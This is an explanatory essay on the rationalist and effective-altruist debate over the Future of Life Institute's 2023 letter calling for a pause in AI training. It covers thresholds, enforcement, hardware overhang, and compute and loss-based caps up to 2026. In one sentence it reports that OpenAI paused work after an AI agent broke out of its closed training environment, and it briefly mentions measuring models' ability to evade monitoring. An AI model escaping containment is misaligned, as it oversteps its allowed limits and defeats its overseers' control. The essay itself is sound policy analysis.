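# How LessWrong and the rationalist community reacted to the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

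## The letter and the people who argued about it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, chiefly AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI co-founder, organized the letter. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

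Some of the most detailed arguments about the pause letter took place on LessWrong, a public forum whose readers had discussed for years whether advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. They call this danger existential risk. Quite a few of these readers refused to sign the letter, even though some of them were more frightened of AI than most of the signers.

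### What FLI asked for

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, then the strongest language model open to the public, on 14 March 2023. FLI dated its letter 22 March, but the argument began only a week later, on 29 March. Early that morning, Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the text in *FLI open letter* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and shares many members with LessWrong. Kahn (2023) reported the letter in Fortune the same morning, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. A press embargo probably explains the delay, and one EA Forum reader believed somebody had broken it.

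FLI made four main requests, in this order:

1. All AI labs should immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months. (A training run is the one-off computation, often lasting months, that produces a new model.) The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors".
2. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should step in and impose a moratorium.
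3. Labs and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, with outside experts auditing them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".
4. In parallel, developers should work with policymakers on regulation. FLI wanted new authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

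FLI wrote that the letter was not a call to stop AI research, and it wanted labs to go on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. It also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power behind them grew. FLI responded, "We agree. That point is now."

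FLI gave a mix of reasons for the pause. Its letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and in the same paragraph whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace them. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of 31 March, put more emphasis on near-term harms, which do not depend on AI escaping human control. He listed bias, disinformation, autonomous weapons, and damage to labor markets and the environment, but did not mention extinction. A LessWrong reader who cared mainly about extinction could reasonably wonder whether the letter represented their concerns.

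The number of signers is a little uncertain. Kahn counted over 1,100 on 29 March. Akhil claimed more than 30,000 two days later, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put 27,565 on a PDF copy it made on 5 May. Its staff had probably removed names they could not verify, since the list had included false names in the first days. The total on FLI's website later reached 31,810.

### LessWrong and Zvi Mowshowitz

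The people around the forum LessWrong and its related blogs call themselves rationalists. They are a loose community interested in reasoning better, and many of them feared advanced AI well before ChatGPT existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong in 2009, had by then worked for two decades on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend.

The forum's reaction matters because of that history. Many LessWrong critics of the letter agreed that AI was dangerous but disputed that a pause was the right response. Some also worked in AI safety and knew which labs could train which models. A worried person can learn more from their objections about whether a pause would work than from those of an economist who thinks AI is harmless and so naturally opposes a pause.

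Most of the early comments under the LessWrong copy of the letter were critical. Tristan Williams, who disagreed with them, called them "brutal" in a reply to Stein-Perlman. Commenters criticized the limit FLI had chosen, predicted trouble once a pause ended, and complained about the unverified signatures. Several did not want governments involved. One commenter thought a six-month pause would be pretty good and would have signed a letter asking only for that. This person disliked FLI's complaint about "unelected tech leaders", preferring competent leaders to elected ones, and believed that almost nobody in government understood the case for existential risk. They cited the handling of Covid as a warning and, after sleeping on the decision, did not sign.

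The letter got a kinder reception on the EA Forum. A member writing as JWS had more faith in governments than the LessWrong commenters did, wondered if this was a difference between Britain and America, and did not see how things would go well with neither a letter nor government action. Geoffrey Miller signed the letter and argued that Americans, 4% of the world's population, were imposing a deadly risk on everyone else without asking. He said they were using fear of a foreign rival as an excuse, as they had with the atomic bomb.

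The longest favorable response from within the community came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who posts as thezvi. LessWrong readers knew him for his writing on Covid, and he had turned to AI less than two months earlier. His *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* appeared on about 30 March. He did not sign the letter, but he was glad it existed. He thought the pause itself would hardly slow anything down but would be useful practice, because labs that managed to cooperate once on something small would find it easier to believe in cooperation later, when it might be necessary. He argued that waiting until coordination was plainly needed would mean starting too late. He did not expect the pause to happen, but would have been "thrilled" if it had.

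Mowshowitz also went through the objections one by one, and he was hard on people who demanded a full political plan from a two-page letter. He told those who feared government that the six-month pause was not a government program, since at most four labs could train anything beyond GPT-4 in that time and they only needed to agree among themselves. This defense fails because it covers only FLI's first request. FLI also asked for a government moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly, so the commenter who objected to that had read the letter correctly.

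### Who signed and who refused

Whether someone signed the letter was a poor indicator of how worried they were about AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both led work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small AI alignment organization, and they agreed that FLI had asked for far too little. Yudkowsky did not sign, but Soares did because he saw the letter as a step in the right direction.

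In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in Time magazine on the evening of 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed the letter. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected those who had signed, but that FLI was "understating the seriousness of the situation". FLI had written about AI that competes with humans, while he feared the smarter-than-human AI that would come after it and thought a lab might build it without noticing. He expected such a system, if built under anything like current conditions, to kill everyone on Earth.

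He argued that a six-month pause was too short for the safety work. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. They would also have to get it right on the first serious try, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use in a training run, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as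 a call for nuclear strikes. He denied this in a note of 31 March, saying he meant that a nuclear power's threat to retaliate should not protect its datacenter. He added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

Whether the plan seems reasonable depends heavily on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. One EA Forum reader, who put the chance under 20%, called the plan insane. Another thought a response of roughly that size could be right even if the chance was only 10 to 20%.

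Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, was friendly with the community but stood further from it. He was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, published at about the same time as Mowshowitz's post, he explained why he had not signed the letter. He could imagine backing a pause, and thought that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to persuade him. But first he wanted the signers to explain whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press or the internet, why the pause should last six months, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. He also asked whether some of them had been mocking GPT as a stupid text machine until the week before.

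Aaronson noticed that Yudkowsky's camp could answer all of his questions. They hold that AI differs from the printing press because it could become to people what people are to orangutans, and that six months is much too short but better than no pause. They also hold that scaling is safe once researchers can explain mathematically why a system won't do harm, and that GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive. Aaronson found this position consistent but did not share it, because he saw "a few too many gaps" in the story leading from one training run to the death of his children. He was puzzled instead by the signers who belittled both GPT and the fear of an AI apocalypse. His questions are a stronger objection to those signers than to the pause. Mowshowitz, for instance, readily said that he would not have paused the printing press, and that training could resume once the existential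 risk was acceptably small.

Mowshowitz collected other verdicts on the letter. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google's AI lab DeepMind, signed. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, didn't agree with every line but signed because he thought the letter was a good reality check. The economist Robin Hanson opposed it and saw little risk from AI. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, declined to sign because she believed that language models would not lead to AI with general, human-level abilities, and that the labs' enthusiasm for them was therefore keeping researchers away from more dangerous work. Almost nobody else gave this reason. The most vocal opponent, the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen, warned of losing to China and doubted that governments could manage any of this well.

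### What the labs did

FLI needed the AI labs to cooperate, but few people who worked at them signed the letter. On 30 March, Fortune (2023) found nobody from OpenAI among the signers, though FLI was still vetting names. A day later, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai was not ready to pause Google's work.

In April, some LessWrong members asked OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, in *Request to AGI organizations*, to work out what they thought of a pause and publish their answers. To the members' knowledge, none of the three had released a statement on either FLI's letter or Yudkowsky's article. They argued that even a conditional answer would help, because if one lab announced that it would pause provided a certain rival did too, the rival could respond. A lab with good reasons for silence could at least say that it was staying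 silent on purpose. Among the letter's signers, they counted seven DeepMind researchers and engineers, none from Anthropic and "probably 0" research scientists from OpenAI.

Some LessWrong users doubted that the request was wise. One commenter expected the labs to write something aimed at their investors and then feel bound by it. They would have preferred to ask each lab at what point its work would become too dangerous to continue, even if its competitors carried on. Another suspected that the labs were silent because competition law makes it risky for rivals to discuss slowing down together.

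Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the letter on 13 April, by video link to an event at MIT. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported his complaint that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that an earlier version from FLI claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which he denied: "We are not and won't for some time." According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues FLI had left out entirely.

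Altman was describing OpenAI's existing plans, which were not a pause in FLI's sense. He named no length of time, offered no way to check, and committed no other lab.

No lab followed FLI's request in the six months after the letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described AI development in September as "still charging ahead", and Gizmodo (2023) judged in October that progress had sped up. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he saw as stuck in a "race to the bottom". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all since trained models far stronger than GPT-4.

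People were still discussing the request to the labs three years later. In the summer of 2026, FLI's newsletters reported that AI companies had commented on a pause and that more than 1,000 of their employees had asked for the option of a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised lab employees for asking to prepare the means of slowing down without yet demanding a slowdown.

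## The six-month, GPT-4 limit

FLI wanted labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, until they had protocols that made new systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. It wanted governments to force the labs to stop if they refused. People on LessWrong and related blogs criticized each part of this proposal.

### Why six months?

Aaronson asked the signers why they had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years. The choice confused him until a friend in academic AI, who had long been skeptical of AI doom, explained why he had signed. Researchers had started writing papers about the safety of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 made those papers obsolete a few months later. They were now writing about GPT-4 and did not want those papers to become obsolete too. Aaronson concluded that six months might not be long enough to save civilization but was just long enough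 to get papers into AI conferences.

Mowshowitz found this far too cynical. He thought that nobody could accomplish anything in six weeks, that nobody would agree to six years, and that six months was a reasonable guess at what the labs might accept. That doesn't explain why six months would be enough for the safety work. He also didn't think the pause would set the labs back much. They could keep collecting data and improving GPT-4, then train a GPT-5 almost six months better than the one they had put off. According to SiliconANGLE, Altman said OpenAI had recently held GPT-4 back for just as long between training and release.

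Alexis Hunt, commenting under Aaronson's post, would have chosen 18 months. Hunt wanted a deadline long enough for a government to write sensible rules but short enough to force it to act. Hunt argued that if the deadline was too short, the government would miss it and grant an extension, and would then find it hard to refuse another.

Some readers overlooked the importance of the words "at least" in FLI's letter. One LessWrong commenter imagined that the letter succeeded and the labs then announced protocols that they said made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The commenter did not believe such protocols existed. But if a signer said so at that point, the labs could ask why that person had signed a letter saying the protocols could be found within six months, and would be right not to trust them again. Another reader replied that FLI had asked for at least six months, so someone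 who thought the protocols did not exist could sign and mean an indefinite pause. The commenter agreed that they had misread the letter, but still refused to sign, because of the part about governments.

### When would it end?

The reply that the letter asked for "at least" six months answers one objection but raises another, that a pause lasting until the protocols exist is effectively a ban if nobody knows how to write them.

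Mowshowitz's biggest worry about the letter was FLI's demand that labs develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. He compared this to the burden that American regulators put on new drugs and nuclear plants, but thought it would be even heavier, and he doubted that any new technology with large effects on society could meet it. He thought it reasonable to want a full halt, but believed that people who wanted one should say so, as Yudkowsky had. He would have asked developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish a risk assessment before deploying it. "Certain" is stricter than FLI's "confident", but he applied it to a much narrower question. Elsewhere in the same post he settled for "highly robust checks" and did not ask for mathematical proof.

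One LessWrong commenter thought that labs could already meet FLI's standard by showing that a model is too weak to do serious damage, even if they could not yet show that a strong model is aligned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had tried a test of this kind on GPT-4 before its release. Mowshowitz was glad that it had, but did not think the test would have caught a dangerous model. ARC had tested a substantially weaker version than the final one, and less than two weeks after the release OpenAI gave GPT-4 plug-ins, which let it use other software. Mowshowitz thought a much better test would still cost a tiny fraction of what training costs.

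Another commenter expected the people in charge of a pause to say every six months that they were not yet convinced and to ask for six more. A defender of the letter replied that the standard was debatable and that the labs could use the first six months to debate it. That is a good reason to begin a pause, but it leaves open how the pause would end. Aaronson had asked the signers when they would accept that the risks of pausing exceeded the risks of scaling. FLI's letter doesn't answer this because it never treats a longer pause as having downsides.

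### The government fallback

The commenter who refused to sign over government involvement called FLI's fallback of a government moratorium a rather empty threat, since FLI could not make any government act. They also feared it would work, because they expected a government to hand vague but significant power to bureaucracies, where factions would compete for it and often nobody would be able to change course. They thought one could at least argue with the people who ran the labs in the spring of 2023. They said realistic, concrete stories of how government involvement could go well would change their mind, but they had not seen any. Henry Kautz, commenting on Aaronson's post, thought it was wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to stop at six months or at language models.

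Mowshowitz replied that the first step was voluntary. This leaves out half of what FLI asked for, as the previous section explained. He admitted that lasting government enforcement would have very serious downsides, and that he had no idea how to do it without creating a dystopian nightmare.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or how it worked. One commenter therefore called FLI's request "kind of nonsensical", because nobody outside OpenAI could know whether a new system would be more powerful. The commenter thought the limit made sense only if FLI was aiming at OpenAI alone. Others thought it would affect only OpenAI in practice, and some of them worried about OpenAI's lead. One said they knew of nobody else training a system with more computing power than GPT-4. Someone replied that this proved little, since Google and DeepMind had revealed earlier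 models only when they published papers on them. Google's PaLM-E, which could control a robot, was arguably more powerful than GPT-4 already.

The angriest critic asked what harm GPT-5 would do. FLI had asked a series of alarming questions without saying which applied to the next model, so this commenter considered them one at a time. The commenter thought propaganda was an unlikely answer, because OpenAI had safeguards and states could produce propaganda without its help, and that GPT-5 wouldn't take truckers' jobs. If FLI meant that GPT-5 might outsmart and replace humanity, OpenAI probably shouldn't train it after six months either. I find this last point hard to answer on the letter's own terms, though a supporter could say that the reason to wait was that nobody knew what GPT-5 would be able to do.

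Mowshowitz defended the threshold on practical grounds. A big training run is slow and expensive, and it takes expertise, good data and a lot of specialized equipment. By his count, at most four labs could then manage a run beyond GPT-4. Every later step is easy by comparison. A small group can build tools on top of a finished model, and he saw almost no hope of controlling what people did with Llama, a Meta model that was already circulating freely. He could not see what else any prohibition could cover.

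He was probably right that training runs were the easiest thing to restrict. But one commenter, who feared advanced AI and wanted it to come later, declined to sign because labs that could not use more computing power would look for ways to get more out of what they had. The commenter believed that progress toward human-level AI depended mostly on such research for the time being, so a limit on scale would speed up the wrong kind of work.

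### A cap on growth

Within days of the letter, a LessWrong user proposed a numerical limit. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would let the largest training runs grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, had suggested the figure. The user modeled the proposal on the 2°C climate target, which people can support for different reasons and with different policies in mind.

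The author measured training compute, the total number of calculations in a run, and set the cap for 2022 at $10^{24}$, about the size of that year's runs. For any year $t$, the cap $C$ is then

$$\log_{10} C(t) = 24 + 0.2\,(t - 2022).$$

The cap rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%, so it doubles every 18 months and grows a hundredfold in a decade. Actual training runs had been growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, slightly more than tripling. At that rate they would become 100,000 times larger in ten years, which would take 25 years under the cap.

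The author put GPT-4's training compute at $2.8 \times 10^{25}$, about 18 times the cap for 2023. The logarithm of that number is 25.447, so the cap would reach GPT-4's level after $1.447/0.2$, or 7.24, years, in late March 2029. The proposal was in effect a six-year halt, much longer than the six months FLI had asked for.

The six-month, GPT-4 limit avoids two of the problems with the letter. Anyone who knows the size of a training run can tell whether it is allowed, and the pause ends on a set date without anyone having to certify that AI is safe. But it ends then even if nobody has learned anything about safety. One commenter would have preferred a moratorium that lasted until researchers could show some measure of progress in understanding AI.

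The author also tried to account for more efficient methods. If an innovation let a lab reach the same results with a tenth of the compute, each calculation would count as ten. To measure such gains, a commenter suggested using a basket of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. The author liked the idea and compared it to the way economists measure inflation. By the next day, the commenter had realized that labs could get around the measure by moving into new kinds of problem that the basket did not include.

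Enforcement remained as difficult as before. A critic objected that every lab except OpenAI would have to accept second-class status until 2029. The author had chosen 2022 as the starting point so that nobody could get a looser cap by delaying negotiations. The author also noted that the world had managed to limit nuclear weapons even though some countries already had them. The critic answered that those countries could threaten the others, while OpenAI could not. The author replied only that 0.2 OOMs was a target rather than a policy.

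### GPT-5 and the models that passed GPT-4

Many people arguing about the letter assumed that it would interrupt the training of GPT-5. In April 2023, Altman denied that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which suggests that there was nothing to interrupt yet. Gizmodo quoted him calling the letter "sort of silly" on this point. At the same event, he said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (BigDATAwire, *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models*, 2023). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

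Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, and in December it said the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks. So the commenters who thought the pause would bind only OpenAI were probably wrong.

When a model first passed GPT-4 depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the score. A regulator who had used MMLU to define "more powerful than GPT-4" would soon have needed a different test.

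Training compute has also become a weaker guide to a model's capability. The research group Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Its index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, shows the best models improving almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The commenter who expected labs to get more out of limited compute had identified a real weakness in the threshold, although the labs did so without being forced to by a pause.

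### A new yardstick in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI itself proposed a measure for limits on AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs should compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

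GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when their loss reached about 0.76. At least inside OpenAI, "more powerful than GPT-4" could have meant a loss below 0.91 on this code.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one such metric. He quoted a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, who was unsure it was the right one but thought it much better than compute alone. Much of labs' progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A limit on compute doesn't account for that progress, while loss falls whether a lab uses more compute or better methods.

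Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted labs to agree on a series of limits and to pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. They also said that OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. FLI's critics had raised much the same questions in 2023.

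Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't account for RL. Labs can shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a cap on loss would encourage labs to put more effort into RL, which might be more dangerous.

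The figures for four OpenAI models show how poorly a model's loss can reflect its capability. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of capability, where higher is better.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose the labs had agreed not to train any model to a loss below 0.90. OpenAI could have trained o3, the strongest model in the table, but not GPT-4.5, which was weaker than both o3 and o1.

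Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each lab also tests loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not scores. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) noted that Kaplan raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the labs, which neither of OpenAI's essays had mentioned.

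## What could go wrong when a pause ended

Some people who feared advanced AI thought that if the labs paused as FLI asked and then started again, the world would be in more danger than if they had never paused. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued this in two Twitter threads soon after the letter came out. On 7 April 2023 a reader relayed both threads in a comment under Kelsey Piper's *Is it time for a pause?* (2023). Piper, a journalist who wanted AI development to slow down, shared some of Barnett's worries.

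Barnett's main fear was a hardware overhang: computing power that has built up but that nobody has yet used for training. His argument has four premises:

1. While a ban on large training runs lasts, chips and algorithms keep getting better.
2. The ban may end suddenly. Barnett's example was a global war that the United States wanted powerful AI to win.
3. Developers would then jump straight to far larger runs than anyone had tried before.
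4. A sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can test their safety ideas as they go, and not everything has to work on the first try.

A longer ban would lead to a bigger jump when it ended. Barnett expected people to notice this and extend the ban to delay the jump, which would make it even bigger.

### How big a jump?

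Suppose the largest feasible training run grows fourfold a year, whether or not the rules permit anyone to carry it out. After a pause of $t$ years, labs can jump by a factor of

$$J = 4^t.$$

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a six-month pause permits a twofold jump when it ends, and a three-year pause permits a 64-fold jump. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Barnett spoke of labs scaling up by a factor of a million, which would take a pause of about ten years at that rate.

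Fourfold is a reasonable growth rate, though perhaps a little low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. It also cites an estimate that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year, which adds to the jump. The table compares several growth rates.

| What keeps growing during the pause | Growth per year | Jump after six months | Jump after three years | Time to six OOMs |
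|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, as in the example | 4× | 2× | 64× | 10 years |
| Compute, at the 2026 estimate | 5× | 2.2× | 125× | 8.6 years |
| Compute at 5× and algorithms at 3× | 15× | 3.9× | 3,375× | 5.1 years |
| Only the computing power a dollar buys | 1.3× | 1.15× | 2.3× | 50 years |

The last row uses a figure from Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause. By her figure, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Training runs grew much faster, mainly because labs spent more on them. If a pause removed the reason to buy more chips, the jump would shrink toward the figure in the last row.

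It probably wouldn't shrink that far, because labs also need chips to serve their customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development under restraint, assumes that installed compute keeps growing whatever a lab does. That assumption is more natural for 2026 than for 2023, when labs had far fewer paying customers.

### Would the restart be sudden?

Governments could lift a ban slowly, for instance with a cap that rises each year, as in the 0.2 OOMs proposal. Barnett agreed that this could work in theory but thought relying on it was very risky. A ban could also end early without a war. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had posted the letter on the EA Forum, worried that the United States might see China catching up and call the pause off.

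Belrose argued that even a gradual end would not fully solve the problem, because training runs would still grow faster than they would have without a pause. This is true if the labs are to catch up. In the example above, after a three-year pause, runs would have to grow 16-fold a year to catch up within another three years. Regulators could instead let runs grow fourfold a year from the old level and stay three years behind permanently. But the chips for a much larger run would exist all that time, and somebody would have to keep stopping people from using them.

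How a lab uses its spare chips matters a great deal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In its model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the lab's compute quadruples every year. A lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

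It could also go on using half. If quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, which is Gan's example, a lab that starts a year late works twice as fast from the first day. The time $T$ it needs, in months, then satisfies

$$2\,(2^{T/12} - 1) = 2^{18/12} - 1,$$

so $T$ is about 11 months instead of 18. The year's pause delays the final system by only five months, and people have less time to react to each step on the way.

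Barnett's fourth premise was the least controversial. Belrose wrote that nearly all the major researchers on both sides accepted it, and Yudkowsky's argument that nobody would survive to learn from a failure relies on a similar idea. Gan's model omits the premise because it bases the danger of training a stronger system on how much capability increases, not how fast. Gan calculates that a lab could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% by first putting all its compute into safety, then repeating the normal path while still using its spare chips for safety. Both numbers rest on another group's guesses, and they can't show that a sudden restart would be safe.

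Mowshowitz thought the overhang would be negligible after a six-month pause, but a real worry if labs paused for much longer and somebody then resumed. The arithmetic supports him on the six-month pause. Even a twofold jump is probably too high an estimate for 2023, because OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. He had no easy answer for long pauses, though he pointed out that the alternative was a race at full speed. The lack of an answer is a little awkward for him, because he valued the short pause mainly as practice for more serious cooperation later. If that cooperation meant a pause of several years, Barnett's problem would apply to it.

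### OpenAI's lead

Barnett also thought a pause would waste OpenAI's lead. A lab that is well ahead can slow down when its systems become dangerous without being overtaken, but close competition gives labs a reason to cut corners. He added that better algorithms were making powerful AI cheaper to train, so a limit on scale might bring in more competitors.

A LessWrong commenter made the same case and preferred OpenAI to Meta, Baidu or the Chinese government, because OpenAI at least had a safety plan. As evidence of OpenAI's lead, the commenter said that Google's chatbot Bard was worse than GPT-3.5 and that four of the 22 people who wrote a major DeepMind paper had moved to OpenAI within a year. Someone replied that Google had described at least two internal models better than the one behind Bard.

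Piper thought that if OpenAI could not train GPT-5 for six months, other labs might rush to train models the size of GPT-4. OpenAI would then feel more pressure when the pause ended, and might attempt a larger run than it had planned. She would have preferred a policy that burdened every lab, and was more enthusiastic about outside audits of each new generation of models.

Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI was ahead in the ways that mattered, and thought a lead that six months could destroy was not worth much. He also pointed out that the argument only works if OpenAI would give up its lead at the right moment, which seems the best reply to it. Google's Gemini caught up with GPT-4 within nine months, so OpenAI lost much of its lead anyway, without having used it to pause.

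The argument is stronger for countries. Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A group whose draft treaty appears below thinks that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. FLI had asked for a pause that included all key actors, and one LessWrong commenter replied that a pause helps less ethical competitors only if it is unenforced. Others asked how anyone would enforce a pause against a foreign government.

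### Better algorithms instead of bigger runs

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, was almost certainly the LessWrong commenter who feared that labs would respond to a cap by getting more out of the same compute. The comment ends with links to two of his forum posts. Byrnes thought research mattered more than scale in 2023, but expected scaling up known techniques to matter more later. He had some sympathy for the letter as practice or as a message, but not enough to outweigh his objection.

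*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many of a set of known techniques labs could still have discovered under various limits on compute. It concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though they might slow it if regulators set them at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used by the leading models of 2025. FLI's limit was at the level of the strongest public model at the time, so it would have left researchers plenty of compute for finding new techniques.

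*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry less. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that the others in the literature contributed less than a further tenfold gain.

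They attributed most of the remaining gain to improvements that help more at larger scales. The most important was the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolated that it was about 77 times as efficient at the compute labs used in 2017. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of the progress they could account for.

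The two studies are compatible, because labs may be able to discover a technique under a cap but gain much less from it than they would with more compute. That weakens Byrnes's objection to a low cap, but only slightly weakens his objection to FLI's cap, under which labs could still have trained models as large as GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues also ran their experiments on tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and studied only pretraining. The reasoning models that sped up progress after 2024 owe much to later stages of training, so Byrnes was probably right about the cap in the letter.

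### A limited amount of delay

Barnett suggested that society might tolerate only so much delay, and that it would be better to save that delay for systems closer to being seriously dangerous. Safety researchers would then also have stronger models to study. This concern differs from the fear of raising a false alarm because it applies even if everyone still trusts the people who called for the first pause.

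Piper partly agreed. She thought the most important thing was to pause before training a model that could make humans obsolete, and that an earlier pause was valuable mostly if it helped people do that. But she also thought 2023 was a golden age for alignment research, because researchers finally had models worth experimenting on, and in her ideal world the pause would have started at once.

Mowshowitz did not expect anyone to know with confidence when AI was one step away from being dangerous. If he was right, people who saved their delay for the last moment might never use it. The amount of delay available may also not be fixed. A successful pause could make the next one easier, as Mowshowitz hoped, although one reader of Piper's post was not convinced that practice at pausing justified a bad policy.

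Gan's model can support either side. Later safety research may be more productive, and its results have less time to become outdated, but waiting leaves people unprotected against the systems that arrive first.

### The debate in autumn 2023

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organized a debate about pausing AI among people who mostly thought AI was dangerous. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists read, summarized the debate the next month. The organizers had found nobody to argue for a simple six-month pause. Alexander called FLI's letter a compromise so watered down that nobody really supported it, even though many of the participants had signed it.

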